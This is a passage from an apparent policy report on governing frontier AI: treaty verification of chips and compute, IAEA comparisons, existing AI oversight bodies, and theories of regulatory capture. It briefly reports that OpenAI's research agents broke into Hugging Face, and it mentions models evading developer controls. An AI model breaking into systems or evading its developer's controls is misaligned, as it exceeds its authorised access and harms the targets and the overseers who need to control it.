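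A developer seeking approval would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to consent in writing before a training run began, so either country could block a run anywhere in the coalition. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause training if the model showed worrying abilities.

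These checks only work if inspectors know where the chips are. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. They would submit a register of each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

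Governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers to look for undeclared chips. Inspectors would need physical access to declared facilities to tell whether the chips there were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking.

The 16-chip limit makes cheating slow. Together, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so the times to reach the treaty's two thresholds are:

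10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2 years

A determined cheat could pass the lower threshold in a week without declaring anything, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level. That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years the same ability would take a ninth as many operations, or about 1.1 × 10²³, and the 16 chips could finish in under three months.

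For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal and probably the hardest to enforce, since a new training method can start as an idea in somebody's notebook. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the treaty would give governments powers they could abuse. They think the present course is worse because a few people could end up in control of superintelligence.

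They judged that the plan would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that delay could make it inadequate. They wrote that once a trained model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work suggests that this point is close or has already come. A treaty negotiated now would probably need stricter controls than the draft contains.

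### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many of these proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium, notes that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea of a similar organization for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency alongside national regulators, which would start by assessing risks before training and eventually control releases.

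The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for physical supplies. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs thousands of specialized chips. Few countries can make either, both require large facilities, and inspectors can compare a country's declared stock with what they find. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities in this way, according to Scher and colleagues. There is even a precedent for including Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Taiwan is outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

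The things that nuclear and AI inspectors would measure are less alike. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure will be about the same in 20 years because it comes from physics, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. A finished model is also a file, so someone can copy it in minutes and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from where it was kept.

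The inspectors' powers differ too. IAEA inspectors verify a country's accounts and report to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. They do not decide whether a country may build a reactor, whereas inspectors under MIRI's proposed treaty would have to approve each medium-sized training run before it started. The NPT also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and those countries do not have to accept the full inspections that others do. The AI treaty would put the heaviest burden on the United States and China. In this it resembles the Cold War arms treaties, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases.

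Finally, nuclear inspection has been worth having despite some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues argue that even one failure would be intolerable with superintelligence. If they are right about the danger, an AI agency with the IAEA's record would not be good enough. Someone who expects a single rogue project to do less harm could accept a weaker system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends one in which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, with international oversight.

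### What existing bodies can do

No existing AI body has all the powers these proposals describe. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

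The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but had still not released it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests a company has agreed to or what a good result would mean.

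Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent, since no statute gives it power over them. The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has authority over general-purpose models under the AI Act. The powers of New York's new office fall between these two. The state's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to wait for the state's permission.

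| Body | Part of | What it can demand | What it can forbid | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Commerce Department | Nothing; companies share models voluntarily | Nothing | None | Operating without a permanent leader |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Nothing; companies share models voluntarily | Nothing | None | Operating without statutory powers |
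| AI Office (European Union) | European Commission | Documents, and access to models for evaluation | The Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers in force since August 2 |
| RAISE Act office (New York) | Department of Financial Services | Disclosures, and incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing before release | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 |

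The European Commission's power to withdraw a model is the closest existing equivalent to the final approval in the Sanders and Casar bill. But a company can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, and the Commission then has to find a reason to remove it. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the law does not cover an accident like OpenAI's. The British institute could have tested OpenAI's research model only if the company had offered it.

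A voluntary body with skilled staff may learn more about a model than a body with legal powers whose staff don't know what to ask for. But the voluntary body can't compel a company to give it access.

### The G20's advice to use existing regulators

Before a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). In early September, every member backed a set of American-led principles (Abdullahi, 2026, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting them at their December summit in Florida.

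The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the principles as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) itself is milder. It asks governments to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address, but it does not mention new bodies. It also leaves each country free to make its own policy, which helps explain how the European Union could agree to it while running the AI Office.

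The ministers' main reason is that sector regulators already have the expertise and enforcement tools, and understand the risks in context. For example, a medicines agency knows more about diagnosis than a new AI agency would. The ministers also want companies to have clear and predictable rules, and they ask governments to consider the benefits lost by delaying a useful technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem."

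This reasoning is persuasive for an AI system that reads X-rays or approves loans, because a regulator already supervises the hospital or the bank. It is weaker for the training and internal testing of frontier models, which no sector regulator specifically supervises. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were not being used in medicine, finance or any other regulated field. A government that wanted an agency for such cases could cite the G20's own principle that new rules should fill gaps in existing law.

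## The view that a new agency would protect the largest AI companies

Ministers at the G20 thought existing regulators could handle most uses of AI. Free-market critics object more strongly to a new agency, which they expect to protect OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading developers from competition, whatever its founders intend. They argue that these companies could afford to comply with almost any rule, while a startup that might otherwise have overtaken them could not.

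### Stigler's theory

Economists before George Stigler mostly explained regulation as a government response to market failures such as pollution or monopoly. Stigler (1971) analyzed it as something that industries demand and politicians supply.

Companies want regulation because a government can pay them subsidies or forbid anyone else to enter their market. Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more to them than a subsidy, since a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it.

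Politicians supply regulation because they need votes and money, which a small industry can organize to provide more easily than the general public can. Suppose a licensing rule lets three AI companies charge their American customers an extra $1 billion a year. Each company gains about $333 million, while the average cost to each of 130 million households is less than $8. A company could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still gain more than $300 million. Even if a household could defeat the bill alone, it would save too little to justify an afternoon of reading it. The three companies can also agree on a position in one meeting, but millions of households can't, and each would rather leave the work to the others.

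Stigler concluded that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he accepts that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. A single regulation that companies hated therefore doesn't refute his theory, but allowing for such exceptions also makes it hard to predict from the theory what a particular agency will do.

Later readers have found the claim too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) includes an essay by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who accepts in its title that interest-group politics thrives but adds that "industry often comes second".

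One of Stigler's own tests also points to a more modest theory. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and the railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where more farmers used them, and where the railways mostly carried goods over distances too long for trucks to compete. The outcome depended on how strongly each organized group cared, not only on what the railways wanted. This matters for AI because companies and investors have organized on both sides.

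### How a fixed cost favors size

A rule can protect large companies even if it treats everyone alike. Many of the costs of complying are fixed, meaning that they are about the same for a large company as for a small one. An agency that wants a safety plan, an outside audit and a team to answer its questions wants them from every developer it regulates. Say this costs $50 million a year:

share of revenue = yearly compliance cost ÷ yearly revenue

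- For a company earning $50 billion, $50 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.1%.
- For a company earning $100 million, $50 million ÷ $100 million = 50%.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarized in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The cost would be under 0.08% of annual revenue at that rate.

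The rule also sets a minimum size for a profitable business. If a developer has 20 cents left from each dollar of revenue before paying for compliance, it needs $250 million in revenue just to cover the $50 million. Without the rule, it could have made a profit with a tenth of that revenue.

The $50 million is only an illustration, but there is evidence of the effect. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a 2019 assessment in which California's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost of the state's privacy rules. It also cites *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janßen and colleagues studied Google's app store before and after the European Union's privacy law took effect. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the entry of new apps fell by half.

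*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) examined American regulations since 1970 and found that rising compliance costs hurt small firms and helped large ones. Singla attributes roughly a third of the rise in large firms' market power to regulation. But an app maker is a much smaller business than any frontier developer, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

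An agency might also raise these costs without any company influencing it. As *Law Proofing the Future* points out, the Food and Drug Administration takes the blame if it approves a harmful drug, but hardly anyone notices the patients who suffer while it delays a good one. Officials at an AI agency would have a similar reason to require extra tests. By most scholars' definitions, this would be a mistake rather than capture, but a startup could still run out of money while waiting.

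### Baptists and bootleggers

Stigler's theory does not easily explain why so many people with nothing to gain campaign for regulation. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation in 1983. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because they gained customers when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. The two groups did not need to work together.

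Yandle's theory also helps explain why a law takes one form rather than another. A ban on Sunday liquor sales suited both the Baptists and the bootleggers, but the bootleggers would not have wanted a serious effort to find their stills. The details of a bill, such as who is exempt and which activities it leaves unregulated, may therefore point to a hidden beneficiary.

Writers began applying the theory to AI after Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023. The magazine Reason noted that the other major AI companies quickly applauded the request, and called the result "cozy crony capitalism". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and accepts that many of them are sincere. In its account, the campaigners persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous, the lawmakers ask the leading companies for advice, and the companies suggest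 legal categories that put most of the burden on others. Politicians take little risk in helping the companies because the cause is respectable.

The institute thinks competition gives the companies a motive to have the government slow their rivals down. The technical lead has passed between five or six developers, with about ten more close behind, and the institute estimates that the price of a given quality of AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. The companies might also support a mild rule because they fear a severe one, which is self-interested too but doesn't harm startups.

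Companies that already have lobbyists also have an advantage over companies that don't exist yet. A founder who would have started an AI company in 2029 can't testify against a licensing bill in 2026.

The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any regulation. Most popular regulations have sincere supporters, and somebody usually makes money from them. A law requiring seat belts benefits the companies that make them, but it also saves lives. Yandle's story explains how a bad rule could pass, but we need other evidence to tell whether a rule is bad.

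### Why AI might be easier to capture than other industries

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), a paper by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, argues that AI is unusually open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* draws three reasons from it: the technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These problems make one another worse, because an agency has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes, which gives the companies many chances to influence them, and officials have few other places to go for advice.

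Hiring experts would be of limited help. The article cites federal auditors who found "a severe shortage" of government staff with AI expertise, partly because of pay. It says even well-trained officials would not know how a company uses its systems from day to day, or what it gave up to make them safer.

The article's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act. In 2018 legislators feared that voters would approve a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer, so they hurried to pass their own law, using some language from lobbyists and industry insiders. An early draft defined personal information so broadly that it threatened many small advertising companies, while the dominant platforms could still argue that it did not cover them. After the state created an agency to enforce the law, the large companies commented on its draft rules, paid for research papers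 and hired former officials.

This is a good example of large companies shaping a law they did not want. The pressure for it came from voters and a rich campaigner. *Law Proofing the Future* grants that the law gave users meaningful new rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. On Carpenter and Moss's scale, that sounds like weak capture. It is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that the choice lies "between the status quo and whatever Google might wish the law to be", since Google would presumably have wished for no law at all.

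### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic attracts most of the suspicion because it asks for regulation more often than its rivals. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would be better than no regulation. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that Anthropic would face less competition if he succeeded. A patchwork does multiply fixed costs. If 50 states each had rules that cost $1 million a year to follow, a developer selling nationwide would pay the $50 million in the example above.

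David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, has made this charge most loudly. He accuses Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Sacks called the resulting agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for their driving licenses. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A queue would probably hurt a startup with one product and a year's cash more than a company already selling a model.

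Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, expects the next breakthroughs to come from smaller developers. This is plausible, since Anthropic was itself a small company a few years ago. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller worries that Amodei will be allowed to build a "protective moat" around his business.

Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, offered more specific evidence in his September column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Amodei had just published an essay proposing that the leading companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators. Erickson noticed that Amodei asked Congress to require audits but did not mention product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its products cause. Audits are a fixed cost, while liability grows with that harm, so a selfish incumbent would much prefer audits. If damages came to 0.5% of revenue, a company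 with $50 billion in revenue would pay $250 million and one with $100 million would pay $500,000.

This is a better test than asking whether Anthropic wants regulation, because it distinguishes between kinds of regulation. But an omission from one essay is weak evidence. Liability is also limited as a safety measure, because no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

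Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, pay for much of the campaigning on AI safety. Erickson expects a new agency to take its advisers from the groups they fund and to use METR, the research group, as its evaluator. Sacks has called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This argument goes well beyond Yandle's theory because it has the bootleggers paying the Baptists.

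The overlap would be a problem for the advisory board in the Sanders and Casar bill, which is supposed to be independent. It is weaker evidence of motive, because both investors were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed. They may have invested because they were already worried. Erickson also gets one date wrong. He says Sanders introduced the bill within days of an Anthropic researcher's public resignation on September 8, but Sanders and Casar had announced it on September 3.

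His column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because it releases open models, which anyone can download. Meta could pay for any number of audits, but a developer can't take back an open model after release, so a cautious official might never approve one. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Whether an agency could do both depends on how it designs its approval rules and has little to do with compliance costs.

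### Carney's objection to the word "capture"

Timothy Carney, a columnist at the Washington Examiner, agrees with the critics but objects to the word "capture", which suggests that the public created a regulator and an industry later took it over. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he argues that big business doesn't need to capture the rules because it already "has custody, as the father of the regulations". The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* credits the policy analyst Adam Thierer with a similar observation, that large AI companies often write regulations themselves.

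This view is close to Stigler's original argument that industries acquire regulation from the start. It fits Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and Amodei's call for mandatory testing reasonably well, but not the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid what several of the companies are trying to build and threaten them with dissolution.

But even a bill that didn't originate with an AI company could help the leading ones, depending on how officials read it. Suppose the department stopped new training runs above 10²⁵ operations and let companies keep selling finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep earning money from theirs, while no rival could legally train a larger one. If officials instead read the list of forbidden abilities as strictly as Schlangen does, the leaders' best models would become illegal, and the leaders would lose more than other companies.

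### Whether exemptions solve the problem

In an August post on X, Amodei answered criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, who had spoken on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. As Kahn reports, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. These exemptions are a serious answer to the charge of capture, because they spare smaller companies the fixed cost of compliance, and a company trying to shut out startups would not normally ask for them.

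Exemptions do create a cliff, however. Suppose a rule applies only to companies earning $500 million or more. With the same 20% margin as before, a company just below the line makes a profit of $100 million. Just above it, the $50 million compliance cost cuts the profit to $50 million. To get back to $100 million, the company needs revenue of $750 million:

(20% × $750 million) − $50 million = $100 million

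The exemption thus protects very small companies but penalizes those about to become serious competitors. Legislators could reduce this penalty by phasing in the duties or by having the government pay for the tests, which the Hawley and Blumenthal program might partly do.

Another problem with compute thresholds is that training keeps getting cheaper. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the run costs roughly $14 million, which a startup could raise from investors without much trouble. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, so a threshold at that level would exempt many more companies. Erickson's fear that a startup could not clear an approval process tied to model size is therefore more plausible at the lower threshold, which the Sanders and Casar bill uses. The bill's ban on precursor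 abilities has no size exemption.

There is a case for regulating developers regardless of their revenue, since a break-in involving a small company's model could do as much harm as one involving a large company's. Each exemption for smaller developers weakens the charge that an agency protects incumbents, but it may also let a dangerous system through.

### Companies that oppose regulation

Many large AI companies oppose regulation, though they should want it if it reliably protected them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive" campaign to portray AI rules as pointless bureaucracy. Even companies that ask for rules in public sometimes resist them in private. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI lobbied the European Union not to classify its GPT models as high-risk, a label that would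 have brought strict legal requirements. During the same period, Altman was asking American senators to require licenses.

Free-market critics can answer that a company may dislike regulation in general and still want the rules that hurt its rivals. Singla found that, across American industry, large firms opposed most new regulations but pushed for those that were especially costly for small firms. OpenAI's behavior could fit this pattern, since the European rules would have applied directly to its main product.

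It could equally fit a company that changes its mind or tells each audience what it wants to hear. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the rules a company supports with those it opposes, and checking whether the ones it supports cost small rivals more. Anthropic does fairly well on that test because of the exemptions, but less well if Erickson is right about liability. Reason warned that "skepticism is warranted" when the head of an established company calls for more regulation. The same caution should apply to executives and investors who call for less, since they also have money at stake.

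### When a rule helps a company and the public

Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its residents are better off with the rules. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open and health inspections are cheap to pass. Cars are a closer match for AI, and Kahn doesn't think regulation is the main reason there are so few car manufacturers. Amodei similarly says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. If a developer must spend $1 billion on training, a $50 million compliance bill raises the cost of entry by 5%.

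A rule that weakens competition can be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Imagine that licensing costs AI customers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The benefit is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

and the public comes out ahead, even if Anthropic does too. If licensing lowers the chance only to 1.8%, the benefit is $2 billion and the public loses. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about the agency. Someone who thinks a disaster is close to impossible will see only the higher prices. The critics' best answer to someone who does fear a disaster is that capture would shrink the benefit and leave the cost in place, because companies would still pay for safety tests but would have helped to choose tests they could pass.

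## The view that regulators need more power and more distance from the companies

Many critics, mostly on the left, want stronger regulation because they fear capture. They fear an agency that is too weak to stop the largest companies, or too friendly with them to try, whereas Stigler's followers expect one that shuts out startups. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump "a fool to say no regulation's needed", but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

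### Objections to rules that companies draft

These critics believe AI companies face too little regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Fortune (2026) adds that California's frontier AI law has made this less true. The AI Now Institute sees a "total reversal" in the federal government's stance and a growing reluctance to regulate in Europe. An article in Just Security on Anthropic's Mythos model urges democratic governments to "regulate robustly".

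When Dario Amodei proposed in September that the leading companies slow down together, some of these critics objected to who was proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues that we should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is genuine. The companies also want an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse".

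In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) calls it "a bad joke" and accuses the company of trying to write its own laws. Politico, quoted by Merchant, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

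The Hugging Face break-in was serious but probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which shows how high that threshold is. Officials who wanted to block a model after a similar break-in would have to show that the next break-in was likely to be far worse. A defender of the bill could answer that the government should ban a product only to prevent grave harm, and that California's SB 53 uses similar language.

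Free-market critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too strict, while Merchant thinks the rules it wants are too weak. Both could be right about the same law if it required expensive audits of every developer but almost never stopped a large company's model.

Weak rules can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In this game, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. This theoretical result shows that weak rules could backfire, but not how often they do. Still, it is a reason to worry about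 the G20's preference for existing regulators, who mostly supervise the hospitals and banks that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

### Information capture

Critics who want a more powerful agency need to explain how companies could win over honest officials, because otherwise hiring honest officials would be enough. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) offers one explanation, information capture, which it defines as the use of excessive information to gain control over an agency's rules.

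American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider everything they receive. The law doesn't limit how much a company can send them, whereas courts limit the length of legal briefs. Wagner calls this "filter failure". A company with a lot at stake can keep sending studies, letters and petitions while the agency works on the rule.

Groups that represent the public have to read all this before they can answer it. Many run out of money, or can't explain to their donors why an obscure technical dispute matters. Once these groups drop out, the agency hears mostly from one side, which can also threaten to sue. Officials may then give way on some points. Some are relieved to have the industry write the rule, because they can finish it sooner.

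Suppose an AI department proposes a test for whether a model can automate AI research, and five companies each send it 2,000 pages of experimental results. If an analyst at a nonprofit can read 50 pages a day, reading everything would take

(5 × 2,000) ÷ 50 = 200 working days

If the department allowed 60 days (about 42 working days) for replies, the nonprofit would need five analysts. The analysts would also need access to the companies' models to check the results.

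Wagner thinks information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. It is most likely with technical rules that the public ignores. Wagner and her colleagues looked for coverage of 90 federal standards on toxic air pollution and found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15% of them. Newspapers might also ignore the details of a test for superintelligence, even though they would cover a ban.

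Wagner acknowledges that another legal scholar, Steven Croley, found little or no support for the theory. Croley expects groups with opposing interests to correct biased information. Wagner answers that the cost of taking part may already have driven those groups away.

The clearest AI examples so far involve companies withholding information, which Wagner also counts as a way to raise other people's costs. One expert told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer described something closer to overwhelming people with information. The staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always produce more of.

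*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, excluding very short comments and mass campaigns. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found "little support" for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

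This is evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical comments. But the study compares comments of equal length, so it doesn't account for their total volume, which is central to the theory. It also leaves out private meetings, and its citation counts could miss a company's unpublished data on its own models.

Evidence on business influence over other federal rules is mixed. According to Tran and colleagues, several studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A newer study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-funded groups while rejecting their requests, apparently to protect the rule in court.

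### Cultural capture

Officials can also come to see problems as the industry does. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, developed this idea to help explain why American bank regulators so often favored the banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Kwak argues that people adopt views partly for reasons unrelated to evidence or self-interest, and that officials are more likely to accept a position from people who they see as members of their own group, who have higher status, or who are in their social circle.

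Kwak draws on experiments in psychology and economics. In one, researchers labeled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money, although the labels were effectively random. In another, Swiss military officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the military had formed the platoons at random.

A story from 2010 shows how this might work in a regulator. Staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he thought was from the bureau. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but in fact worked for the agency that regulated the bank. People also often moved between regulators and banks. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak argues that officials could easily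 picture themselves as lobbyists, and that this would affect whom they trusted even if they never applied for such a job.

Kwak thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. Bank regulators had respectable economic arguments for deregulation, and some may simply have believed them. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, made the same concession, writing that regulatory decisions "are always overdetermined", meaning that each has more causes than it needs. The experiments show that status and group loyalty affect small decisions in a laboratory, but whether they explain a decade of banking policy is a matter of judgment.

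The best AI example concerns status. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and may echo the CEO's views. Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of touch and claim that the engineers who build AI are not afraid of it.

However, admiration for AI executives wouldn't push every official the same way, because the executives disagree. An official impressed by Jensen Huang might play down the danger, while one impressed by Amodei might ask for mandatory tests. None of the experts reported that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak thinks bank regulators did with banks, but that may be because there were hardly any AI regulators at the time of the interviews.

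### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. They found the experts through relevant institutions, published lists, web searches and personal referrals, and deliberately invited people with different politics and backgrounds. Most worked in American universities, research organizations, think tanks or advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staffers, and four interviews were with people at European or British think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

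Each interview took place online and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel as important, with an example from the interviews.

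| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States its race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying at private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Presenting the companies' engineers as the only real experts | 7 |
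| Media capture | Paying for sponsored articles or hosting events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views on technology | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending many comments on the government's voluntary guidelines for AI risk | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of bodies that set AI standards | 1 |

The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered for AI at the time. Several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

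Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, which shows that experts widely believe companies do it, but not that it changed any law. The list may also have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues point out that their sample was not random. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to weaken competitors, the main fear of free-market critics. One expert said AI developers weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date now that Anthropic's revenue is running at tens of billions of dollars a year, so experts might answer differently today.

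Wei and colleagues mainly propose building technical expertise outside the industry, with independent funding and public computing facilities. They also recommend giving civil society groups a say before officials draft a law, since people who comment later tend to accept the draft's framing. Other suggestions include independent reviews of rules, more disclosure of lobbying, and stricter ethics requirements for officials. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought little could be done directly about cultural capture. The researchers call their proposals preliminary.

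### Safety techniques as legal arguments

AI companies can set the regulatory agenda through real safety research. One expert told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Legislators who are short of ideas may start from what the companies already do.

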